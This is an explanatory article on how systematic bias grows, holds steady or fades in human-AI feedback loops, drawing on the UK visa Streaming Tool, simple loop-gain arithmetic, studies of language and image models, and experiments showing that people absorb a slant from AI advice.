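# Bias amplification in human-AI feedback loops

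## What a feedback loop is, and when a slant in it grows

Bias amplification in human-AI feedback loops is the growth of a systematic error as it passes from people or records into an AI system, appears in the system's answers or decisions, and returns to the material developers use to build the next version. Computer scientists study it mainly in models that train on their own output, and psychologists in people who take advice from machines. Researchers in both fields worry that an error too small to matter on first use may grow. It may also stay the same or fade, and much of the research is about predicting which will happen.

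A slant, which researchers mostly call "bias", is a systematic departure of judgements or outputs in one direction from a stated reference, such as the truth or the original data. If half the job applications in a pile deserve an interview and a screener passes 53% of the pile, the screener has a slant of 3 percentage points. A screener who wrongly passes as many applications as he wrongly rejects makes mistakes but has no slant. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, training data or subjects. A round is one full pass through the loop, from data to model to output and back to data.

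### One round: UK visa applications

From 2015 until August 2020, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with an automated system called the Streaming Tool. *An inspection of visit visa operations*, by the UK's chief inspector of immigration (Neal, 2023), describes how the tool used data on visa risk, including nationality, to rate each application red, amber or green for the official who would decide it.

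According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), a nationality could be put on a list of "suspect" nationalities if officials had recorded many "adverse events" against it, such as overstaying or working without permission. Applicants of a listed nationality automatically got a red rating, which brought closer scrutiny, and a caseworker who wanted to approve a red application had to justify it to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, against 48.59% of red ones. Each refusal then counted as another adverse event against the nationality, which helped keep it on the list, so the next applicant from that country also got a red rating.

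The difference in success rates does not prove a slant, since red applications may have been weaker on average. Counting refusals is a problem because the tool's ratings can affect them. If applicants from two countries were equally good but the tool rated one country red, extra scrutiny would produce extra refusals for that country, and the record would show a difference that the tool had caused. The remedy is fresh data, meaning data from people or the world that the system's outputs have not influenced. Overstays come closer to this than refusals do, though only people whom officials have let in can overstay.

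In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court, alleging race discrimination and "feedback loops". The charity called the bias "self-amplifying", in an account that EIN, an immigration-law information service, reproduced. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated but withdrew it before a judge could hear the case, so no court ruled on the loop. The Home Office never disclosed how the tool weighted its factors, so outsiders can describe how the loop worked but not how fast a slant grew in it. The tool's replacement at first used four attributes of the applicant, including recent travel and steady employment. Neal records that a list of nationalities for stricter checks came back in October 2021.

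### Amplified compared with what

Bias amplification is an increase in slant relative to a named baseline, and three baselines are in common use.

In machine learning, bias amplification is usually measured against the training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) defines it as a model making certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training-data statistics would suggest. By this definition, a model can be badly slanted without amplifying bias. For example, according to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a model that assigns a label to men and women at different rates amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in its training data. Amplification in this sense can be measured after a single training run and doesn't require a feedback loop.

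Psychologists take a person's earlier judgements as the baseline. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for instance, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested people alone before pairing them with a slanted AI. If people's judgements become more slanted than this baseline, that is evidence that they absorb the AI's slant. It does not show whether their altered judgements ever reach the training data of a later model.

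The remaining baseline is the previous round, and using it requires running the loop. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text and checked after each round how evenly they recognised the occupations of women and men from short biographies. The gap between the sexes generally rose, to between 14 and 20 depending on the set-up. With human-written text it stayed roughly between 11 and 13, so repeated training alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Some researchers measure from the start of the loop instead. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared every later model with the first one that carried the trait under study, and counted amplification only if a score on a 100-point scale rose by at least 15 points. Amplification by that standard was rare in most of their settings. Taori and Hashimoto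 (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, used a still earlier baseline, the original human-labelled data.

Evidence about one baseline does not carry over to another. A model may exaggerate a slant in its training data in a single run, but the slant won't accumulate if developers build the next version from fresh data. People may also pick up a slant from a chatbot without writing anything that a later chatbot trains on. Most experiments on people cover only this half of the loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that earlier studies looked mainly at AI's influence on humans and left out humans' influence on AI. A whole loop is hard to observe in real use because companies hold most of the necessary data and rarely publish them. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) list what a researcher would need from every round: the recommendations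 users saw, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

The visa loop ran through a government record, but loops can close in other places. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and classifies loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

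| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be judged | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so later recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | What the person is actually like | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the system can measure about the person | A borrower repays a loan and her credit score goes up |
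| Outcome | The result that the system is trying to predict | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender finds out who repays only among the people it lent to |

Several of these loops can run at once, and lending can involve all five. The visa tool had at least a feature loop, because refusals changed the recorded risk of a nationality. If red ratings swayed caseworkers against applicants, as Foxglove argued, it had an outcome loop too.

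The type of loop does not determine whether a slant grows. Pagan and colleagues simulated a content platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In one version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. After 10,000 steps, one group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another version, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loop corrected the error because clicks on recommended items accurately showed what users liked. These are toy models whose results depend heavily on their assumptions, but they show that not every loop makes a slant worse. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) reports experiments with language models in which the same kind of loop raised one measure of bias and lowered another.

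The phrase "negative feedback loop" can mean opposite things. In engineering, negative feedback dampens a change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room, and positive feedback reinforces it. A Microsoft Research blog post on hiring and university admissions uses "negative feedback loops" for loops that reinforce themselves and leave disadvantaged groups worse off, which an engineer would call positive. The terms "self-reinforcing" and "dampening" avoid the confusion.

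### The arithmetic of growth

The simplest way to see when a slant grows is to give the loop a gain, the factor by which a slant is multiplied in one round. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any system. Write s for the slant in the data now and g for the gain. If everything in the next round's data comes out of the loop, then

next slant = g × s

and the gain decides the matter alone. A slant of 3 points at g = 1.5 becomes 4.5 points after one round, 6.75 after two and about 23 after five. At g = 0.8 the same 3 points dwindle to about 1 over five rounds, and at g = 1 nothing changes.

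Most real loops also take in something from outside. Let a be the share of the data that comes from the loop, and let the rest be fresh data, which have a slant b of their own because people are not perfectly even-handed either. Then

next slant = a × g × s + (1 − a) × b

An equilibrium is a state that one more round leaves unchanged. Setting the next slant equal to s and solving gives

s = (1 − a)b / (1 − ag)

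provided that ag is below 1. With b = 3, g = 1.5 and a = 0.5, the slant settles at 6 points. With a = 0.8 the product ag is 1.2 and there is no equilibrium to settle at (the formula returns minus 3, which means nothing here). The slant then grows until it reaches a ceiling. If the slant is the excess of one answer over an even split, for example, it cannot exceed 50 points.

| Round | No fresh data | Half fresh data (a = 0.5) | One-fifth fresh data (a = 0.8) |
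|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 50 (ceiling) | 5.8 | 34.2 |

After one round, the two mixed loops are less than half a point apart, though one is about to level off and the other will hit the ceiling in round 12. A short experiment could easily miss the difference. A slant that levels off can still be high. At this gain the tipping point is a loop share of two-thirds, and just below it the slant settles at 12 points when a is 0.6 and 42 points when a is 0.65.

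The half-fresh loop also shows that the amount of amplification depends on the baseline used. Once the loop has settled, the training data have a slant of 6 points and the model's outputs have one of 9, so the model amplifies the slant in its training data by half in every round. The slant is no larger than in the previous round, but the slant in the training data is double that in the fresh data.

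Formal models that start from quite different assumptions arrive at a threshold of the same kind. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, describe a society whose members get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Talk among people multiplies errors by a factor α, people catch or forget a share δ of the errors in each period, and developers retrain the AI partly on what people now believe. The errors die out if and only if a single amplification factor is below 1. Without any filtering of AI content, their equations reduce that condition to

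(1 − δ) × (α(1 − μ) + μ) < 1

With made-up values of α = 1.2 and μ = 0.3, people would have to catch or forget a little over 12% of errors in each period. The condition does not depend on how much older training material developers keep. In this model, that material carries the earlier AI's errors, so keeping it slows the process without changing where it ends.

Qiu and colleagues modelled one chatbot that learns from its users while they learn from it. In their model, the whole group locks into a false belief when the number of users, times the chatbot's trust in each user, times each user's trust in the chatbot, exceeds 1. A trust of 1 means giving another's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, even though everyone keeps making new, honest measurements of the truth. The users do not realise that the chatbot's view already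 includes their own, so they count the same evidence again in every round. This repeated evidence grows exponentially while the measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so the measurements' share of the total shrinks towards zero. The result depends on trust not falling as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this holds, since people tend to give less weight to a member of a crowd than to a friend.

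Fresh data therefore protect a loop only while they keep pace with the loop's output. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that retraining a model on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the share of real data is large enough and the first model was close enough to the real data.

The illustration's weakest assumption is that the gain stays the same from round to round. A real gain may be high while a slant is small and drop as the slant approaches its limit. Pagan and colleagues note that this kind of saturation can stabilise a self-reinforcing loop, an effect engineers use deliberately when they design signal amplifiers.

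## How a model exaggerates a slant in its training data

A single training run can turn a slant of 3 percentage points into one of 15, as Glickman and Sharot found in the first two stages of their first experiment.

In stage one, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces. The faces came from a set of 50 that ran in even steps from fully sad to fully happy. Each array stayed on screen for half a second, and participants then judged whether its faces were on average more sad or more happy. Every face had a known place on the scale, so every array had a correct answer, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" for 53.08% of all arrays. That share fell from 56.72% in the first block of trials to 51.87% in the later ones.

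In stage two, the researchers trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on the 5,000 arrays and the participants' answers. They then tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65.33% as "more sad", so the slant grew about fivefold. Networks with other designs gave similar results.

People who learned from the same kind of answers did not exaggerate the slant. Another 50 participants looked at 100 arrays together with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the original 53.08%. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that these people probably had much the same slant before they started, which weakens the comparison.

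To find out where the network's extra slant came from, the researchers trained it on four sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Slant in the labels | Network's accuracy on new arrays | Network's slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
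| Random answers, with a slight excess of "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The last three sets of labels have the same slant but differ in how closely they match the faces. The network reproduced the slant when the labels were nearly correct, but classified every array as "more sad" when they were random. The slant grows because of label noise, which means that similar cases in the training data carry different labels.

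### Why inconsistent labels matter

When the labels are random, the faces carry no information about them, so the network does best by always giving the more common label, which is right 53% of the time. When the labels are nearly correct, the network can predict almost all of them from the faces, so it gains little by favoring the more common one. Participants' answers fall between these two cases, and a small illustrative model shows roughly where.

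Let x be the sadness of an array, on a scale where x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An array is truly "more sad" when x is above 0. Suppose that a person labels it "sad" with probability

P(sad | x) = Φ(kx + c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The number k measures consistency: at a high k nearly everyone gives the same answer to the same array, and at k = 0 the answers ignore the faces. The number c pushes all answers towards "sad".

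Averaged over all arrays, the share of "sad" labels is Φ(c/√(1 + k²)). This share is 0.53 in the experiment, and Φ(0.0753) = 0.53, so c equals 0.0753·√(1 + k²).

Now take a classifier that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always gives the answer it rates most probable. Computer scientists call this rule argmax. The classifier answers "sad" whenever P(sad | x) exceeds one half, which happens when x is above −c/k. Its share of "sad" answers is therefore

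Φ(c/k) = Φ(0.0753 · √(1 + k²) / k)

| Labels | k | Slant the model predicts | Slant of the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with a 3-point slant | very large | 3 points | 3 points |
| As accurate as the participants' (63%) | 0.43 | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a 3-point slant | 0 | 50 points | 50 points |

The model gets both extremes right but explains only half of the slant that the participants' labels produced.

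Part of the shortfall may come from assuming perfect learning. A perfect learner in this model would classify 92.5% of arrays correctly, but the real network classified only 66% correctly. Its reading of the faces must have been noisy too, though the same design reached 96% when it learned from correct answers. A noisy reading, like noisy labels, makes more arrays look ambiguous, and ambiguous arrays get the more common answer. If the network's reading had a correlation of 0.48 with the true x, the network would answer "sad" 65% of the time and be right about 65% of the time, both close to the observed results.

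This account is only plausible, and one figure doesn't fit it. The network matched the participants' kind of labels 69% of the time, but the maximum under the model is about 63%. Perhaps participants reacted to something besides the average, such as one very sad face, and the network learned to do the same.

### Giving the likeliest answer or drawing a sample

The slant in a model's answers also depends on the rule that turns its probabilities into answers, and argmax is only one such rule. Another is sampling, where the model gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. With sampling, the model above would answer "sad" for 53% of arrays, however noisy the labels were.

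Sampling is less accurate than argmax, though. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of women in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. Argmax labels all of them nurses and is right 67% of the time. Sampling keeps the two-to-one ratio but is right only 56% of the time (4/9 for nurses plus 1/9 for doctors). A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore choose argmax, even though it mislabels every doctor.

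A model's faithfulness error is the gap between the slant of its outputs and that of its training data. In the photograph example, the error is 33 points for argmax and zero for sampling. It was about 12 points for the network that Glickman and Sharot trained on human answers.

A classifier that uses argmax can still have a small faithfulness error if it fits its training data exactly, noise included, because it can then behave like a sampler. A new picture that resembles a training picture labelled "doctor" gets the label "doctor", and such pictures appear about as often as they did in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto take this idea from an earlier conjecture, which experiments support but nobody had proved when they wrote. Glickman and Sharot's network was unlikely to behave this way because they trained it with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to discourage memorising.

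Text generators usually work somewhere between the two rules. A language model chooses one word or word fragment at a time, and a setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities before each choice. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

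If a model gives two words probabilities of 53% and 47%, then at a temperature of 0.5 the software squares both, which gives 0.281 and 0.221, or about 56:44 after rescaling. At 0.2 the split is 65:35, and at 0.1 it is 77:23. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 therefore increases the same trained model's slant from 3 percentage points above an even split to 27.

### Early work on when amplification appears

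Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the best-known early measurement of this effect in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new pictures. Across all activities, the slant grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where the training data already favoured one sex by at least 70 to 30. In a second task, recognising objects, it grew by an average of 3.6 points.

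The model amplified the slant because it always picked the highest-scoring combination of labels, a rule called argmax. Zhao and colleagues kept the trained model but changed how it picked labels, requiring the sex ratio for each activity across the whole batch of test pictures to stay close to the training ratio. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method works only on a large batch, because a sex ratio can't be calculated from a single picture.

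Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 measure mixed different types of amplification and ignored differences in how common each group was. They proposed a replacement, which *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* then used in controlled tests. The study divided everyday images into two arbitrary classes and turned some into negatives, more often in one class than in the other. The networks had to name each image's class. Whether an image was a negative served as its "group", a stand-in for an attribute such as sex.

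The networks amplified the link between group and class only when it was partial, since there was nothing to amplify without a link and a perfect link could not get stronger. Amplification was greatest early in training, when the networks had learned to spot negatives but not yet to recognise the objects, and it declined as they got better at recognising them. When the class was easy to see and the group was hard, the networks at first reduced the slant.

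The labels in these tests were consistent, so label noise can't be the cause. But the tests and the face experiment both involve uncertainty. A network that can't yet identify an object, like one trained on contradictory answers, does best by relying on whatever else predicts the label.

Very small networks amplified bias most, probably because they could detect only the easy cue, and large networks amplified it more than medium-sized ones. More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was past a certain size. Developers could use these findings to tune a model, but the setting that minimised amplification was not quite the one that maximised accuracy. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) later showed mathematically that an intermediate training time or strength of regularisation (a penalty on complexity) may avoid amplification.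 They measured amplification differently, by comparing the gap in error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under separate models.

### Measurements on language models since 2025

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary on other researchers' studies, argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who wrote it. Direct measurements of this effect have given less consistent results.

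Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, separated what a model has learned from what the output procedure adds. They had Qwen2.5, a conventional language model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. When they sampled at a temperature of 1, 78.6% of the main characters were women. When they always took the most likely word, 81.7% were. This small rise in the average does not show the change within each prompt. Always taking the most likely word produces the same story every time for a given prompt, so its main character is always a woman or always a man.

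The distortion was larger in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time. LLaDA's learned probabilities gave a story about a manager a 66% chance of having a woman as its main character, but only 21% of the stories it wrote had one. Its default procedure draws a candidate word for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities, so the less likely pronoun, when drawn, is less likely to be kept. That would exaggerate a majority but could not reverse one. Che and colleagues trace a separate shift towards men to the order in which the blanks are filled. The procedure fills in the highest-probability words first, and those words make a male character more likely before any pronoun appears.

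One study compared the log-odds of a female character in LLaDA's stories with the log-odds in the model's learned probabilities across 60 occupations. A procedure that reproduced the learned probabilities would give a slope of 1, but LLaDA's default gave 1.80. Choosing which blanks to fill without looking at the drawn words lowered the slope by only 0.28, so most of the excess over 1 had other causes, including a temperature of 0.5. Drawing the character's gender first, directly from the learned probabilities, kept the output faithful to them at every temperature tested.

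Che and colleagues compared the model's output with its own probabilities, which may already differ from the training data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared output with the training data itself, using OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training text. The sex ratios in the basic model's output closely followed those in the text, but women were under-represented across all occupations. Changing how the model chose its words made little difference, so the arithmetic of a single 53:47 choice may not apply to whole texts.

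A newer version, OLMo 3, leans the other way. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' sex. They tested the base model and the version produced by each of three further training stages. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a 50% share of female characters to 76%.

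The data for the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to explain the shift. In most of the 15 occupations, the workers mentioned in those data were mainly male. Further training therefore moved the model away from the pattern in the data for those jobs, and the cause is still unknown.

### Measurements on image models since 2025

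For image models, researchers can now check the training data directly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent sex of nearly 200 million people in a large collection of captioned web pictures. How often each word appeared with pictures of women or men predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The data therefore matter a great deal, but this percentage doesn't measure amplification, because it would be 100% even for a model that doubled every slant in its data.

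Differences between training captions and test prompts can also make a model seem to amplify bias more than it does. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender stereotypes about jobs considerably, but the amplification shrank drastically once they allowed for such differences. For example, training captions often mention a person's sex, and the test prompts did not.

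Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, raise a similar objection to a study of Stable Diffusion by Bianchi and colleagues. The Bianchi study is one of the studies that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite as evidence of amplification, but it compared the model's pictures with real-world statistics, so it can't show whether the model exaggerated the slant in its training data or reproduced it unchanged.

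Roos and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and varied only the image-generation settings. One setting, guidance, controls how strongly the software pushes a picture towards the requested category. The pictures were less slanted than the training data with weak guidance and few processing steps, and more slanted with strong guidance. In Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps moved the share that fitted the gender stereotype between 94.9% and 98.7%.

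In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on celebrity faces and on fashion photographs, without prompts or guidance. They then compared how often attributes appeared in the training images and in the generated ones. For clear-cut attributes, the average shift in either direction was 0.71 points for faces and 0.98 for fashion, as one would expect from a model that samples from what it has learned. Attributes that are a matter of degree shifted more, by at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for fashion. Some of that may reflect the classifier used to measure them, since many images lay close to its dividing line and a slight change in appearance was enough to move them across it.

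## How people absorb a system's slant: the Nature Human Behaviour experiments

A network's slant can pass through a feedback loop only if it influences the people whose answers will train the next version. Glickman and Sharot tested this step with the network from their face experiment, which answered "more sad" about 65% of the time instead of half. They then ran two more experiments, one with moving dots and one with AI-generated portraits. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, had 1,401 participants, all recruited online. Of these, 620 took part in the main experiments and the rest in supplementary ones.

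### Judging faces alongside a slanted AI

In stage three of the face experiment, 50 new people first judged 150 arrays alone. They answered "more sad" for 52.23% of the arrays in the first of five blocks and for 49.23% in the other four. Practice had removed their small initial slant, and they averaged 49.9% over all five blocks.

Participants then judged another 300 arrays in six blocks. On every trial they answered first, saw the network's answer to the same array for two seconds, and could then change their own answer. They did so on 32.72% of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs, and on only 0.3% of the trials where it matched. In a supplementary experiment, people who saw no other answer changed 3.97% of their own.

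Participants who switched to the network's answer may have been merely deferring to it, with no effect on how they judged the next array. Their first answers are better evidence of a change in judgment, because they gave them before seeing the network's answer to that array. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first block with the network to 61.44% in the last, and averaged 56.3% over the six blocks. Participants had learned the slant from earlier trials and applied it to new faces.

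It is less clear what participants learned. The faces may have started to look sadder to them, or they may have noticed that the AI often answered "more sad" and guessed that when unsure. Many answers could have been guesses, since people in stage one got only 63% of arrays right. The difference hardly matters for a feedback loop, because the recorded answers would be slanted either way. It might matter for how long the effect lasts, since a guessing habit is probably easier to drop than a change in perception.

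Another 50 people went through the same procedure with human partners, whose answers came from earlier participants. The 50 people changed their answer in 11.27% of disagreements. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.6% of the time at baseline and 51.45% of the time with a partner. This was not a reliable change, and there was no trend across the blocks.

### Who gave the answers, and who people thought gave them

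The network and the human partners differed both in their answers and in what participants believed about them. To separate these two influences, Glickman and Sharot added two groups of 50 with false labels. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant, and the other saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. With the two correctly labelled groups, this made a 2 × 2 design that crossed source with label.

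| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Slant in the source's answers | Participants' own "more sad" answers, first to last block | Average rise over baseline | Switched after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 15 points | 50.72% to 61.44% | 6.4 points | 32.72% |
| Network | Human | 15 points | 50.5% to 55.28% | 3.9 points | 16.84% |
| Human | AI | 5 points | 49.0% to 54.6% | 2.5 points | 31.84% |
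| Human | Human | 5 points | No reliable trend | 0.9 points (not reliable) | 11.27% |

How often people switched their answers depended mostly on whether the other answers were labelled as coming from an AI or a person. People who thought they were dealing with an AI switched in about a third of disagreements, whether the answers came from the network or from a person. For people's own first answers, however, the actual source had a reliable effect when averaged over the six blocks and the label did not, though the label's effect grew as the blocks went on.

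*AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives three reasons why people may learn faster from AI than from one another, and two fit these results. The first is that an AI's answers contain less random variation than a person's, so any pattern in them is easier to pick up. The second is that in some domains people believe AI knows more than humans do. The third, that AI can generate persuasive arguments, can't apply here because the network only answers "more sad" or "more happy".

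Part of the source effect also has a simpler explanation, which is that the network's answers were more slanted than the human ones. Dividing each group's average rise by the slant in the answers it saw gives an uptake of 42% for the network labelled as AI and 25% for the network labelled as human. For human answers, uptake was 52% with the AI label and 18% with the human label. On this rough measure, the AI label raises uptake whether the answers came from the network or from people, and uptake is not clearly higher for the network's answers than for human ones. The figures for human answers are very uncertain because they divide a small change by a small slant.

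The flat result with human partners therefore does not show that slants fail to spread between people. If those participants had absorbed 42% of their partners' slant, as participants did with the network's, their "more sad" answers would have risen by only about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from about −1 to +3 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out such a rise. The experiment does show that a strongly slanted AI changed people more than slightly slanted humans did.

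### Moving dots: biased, noisy and accurate advice

In the second experiment, the researchers controlled the advice completely. They showed 120 participants 100 white dots for one second and asked what percentage had moved from left to right. Working alone for 30 trials, participants overestimated by an average of 0.62 percentage points, not reliably different from zero.

Participants then did 30 trials with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The algorithms were simple programs, but participants believed that each was an AI trained for the task. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overstated it by 0 to 49 points, with an average of 25. The noisy one made random errors in both directions, with an average size of 25 points.

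After estimating, participants decided how to weight their own figure against the algorithm's. For example, someone who estimated 53% and gave that figure a weight of 40% would reach a joint answer of 65% if the algorithm's figure was 73%. Participants saw the algorithm's figure only after choosing the weights, so they could not copy it and had to rely on what they had learned about the algorithm in earlier trials.

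| Partner | Slant in participants' own estimates | Average size of participants' errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.62 points | 15.03 points |
| Accurate algorithm | 1.26 points | 13.48 points |
| Biased algorithm | 2.66 points | 14.73 points |
| Noisy algorithm | 1.15 points | 14.36 points |

Only the biased algorithm reliably increased people's slant, and only the accurate one reliably reduced their errors. The comparison between the biased and noisy algorithms is the most informative because both were wrong by the same amount on average. The noisy algorithm's errors cancelled out over many trials, which left people no pattern to learn, while the biased algorithm's errors all pointed the same way. Unreliable advice therefore gives people a slant only when its errors consistently lean in one direction.

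The effect was small but grew with exposure. Participants' slant rose by about 2 points under an algorithm that was 25 points too high. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and the slant it induced averaged 5.03 points and rose by about 1 point per block.

Accurate advice also worked gradually. Another 50 people spent five blocks with the accurate algorithm, and their errors shrank by an average of 3.55 points, with a further improvement of about 0.84 points in each block. Participants made these estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had become better at the task itself. Glickman and Sharot stress that their results do not mean that every AI makes its users more biased. If a system is more accurate than its users, the same learning that can spread a slant will improve the answers that go into the next round.

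Participants were poor judges of how the biased algorithm had affected them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the accurate algorithm about one point more influential than the biased one. They rated the biased and noisy algorithms about equally influential, even though only the biased one had given them a slant.

Glickman and Sharot also claim that the biased algorithm influenced people just as much as the accurate one did. This is harder to establish because a rise in slant and a fall in error are different quantities. One of their methods divided each change by its baseline value, but the average baseline slant was close to zero, which makes the results erratic. The other method scored each algorithm relative to the other two for the same person. The results suggest that the biased algorithm stood out in raising slant as clearly as the accurate one did in reducing errors, but they don't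 show that the two effects were equal in size.

### Portraits of financial managers

The third experiment replaced the artificial tasks with a social judgement and a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion (version 2.1). The researchers generated 100 pictures with the prompt "A color photo of a financial manager, headshot, high-quality". Thirty observers sorted the pictures by sex and race. By majority vote, 85 showed White men, 11 White women, 3 non-White men and 1 a non-White woman. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

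On each of 100 trials, 100 participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had matched the faces for age and attractiveness. Half of the participants then saw the Stable Diffusion pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over another 100 trials. The other half saw fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Finally, everyone repeated the original task.

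People shown the AI pictures chose White men 32.36% of the time before seeing them and 38.20% afterwards. Picking at random would give 16.7%, so they already favoured White men heavily beforehand. Over half of the increase was matched by a fall in the share of Asian women, from 20.24% to 17.14%. In the group shown fractals, the share of White men went from 28.42% to 27.28%. The two groups' changes differ by about 7 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

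This task has no correct answer, so a change in slant can only be measured against the participants' own earlier choices. The fractals rule out an effect of merely repeating the task, but they can't show whether it mattered that the pictures came from an AI. A set of real photographs in which 85% of the managers were White men might have had the same effect. Participants also knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers, and they answered a question about financial managers directly afterwards, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer.

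AI-generated pictures can also push people's judgements away from what the pictures show. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring experiment with 570 US adults that, unlike Glickman and Sharot's, compared AI-generated pictures with real photographs. One group rated job candidates with AI-generated faces, another saw ordinary photographs, and a third saw retouched versions of those photographs. All three groups also rated the same 12 real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI faces recommended 72.5% of the real candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had neither effect.

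A contrast effect seems more likely, in which real people look worse next to very attractive ones. If participants had instead absorbed a standard from the pictures and applied it to everyone, the result would look like the financial-manager result. The researchers chose AI faces for their attractiveness, which other people rated at an average of 5.75 out of 7, against 2.99 for the real faces. Alvero and colleagues caution that the faces also differed in polish and other ways, so their experiment can't show which feature caused the effect, and ordinary AI pictures might not produce it.

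### Whether newer image models show the same skew

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is now an old model, and not all of its successors overrepresent White men as it does. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 2,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. Software classified 77.3% of the people as men for version 2.1, 81.0% for the later SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The share of White people rose from 57.1% for version 2.1 to 62.0% for version 3 Medium. Women's share in version 3 Medium's pictures was still 20.4 points below their average share of the US workforce in these occupations, compared with 27.6 points for version 2.1.

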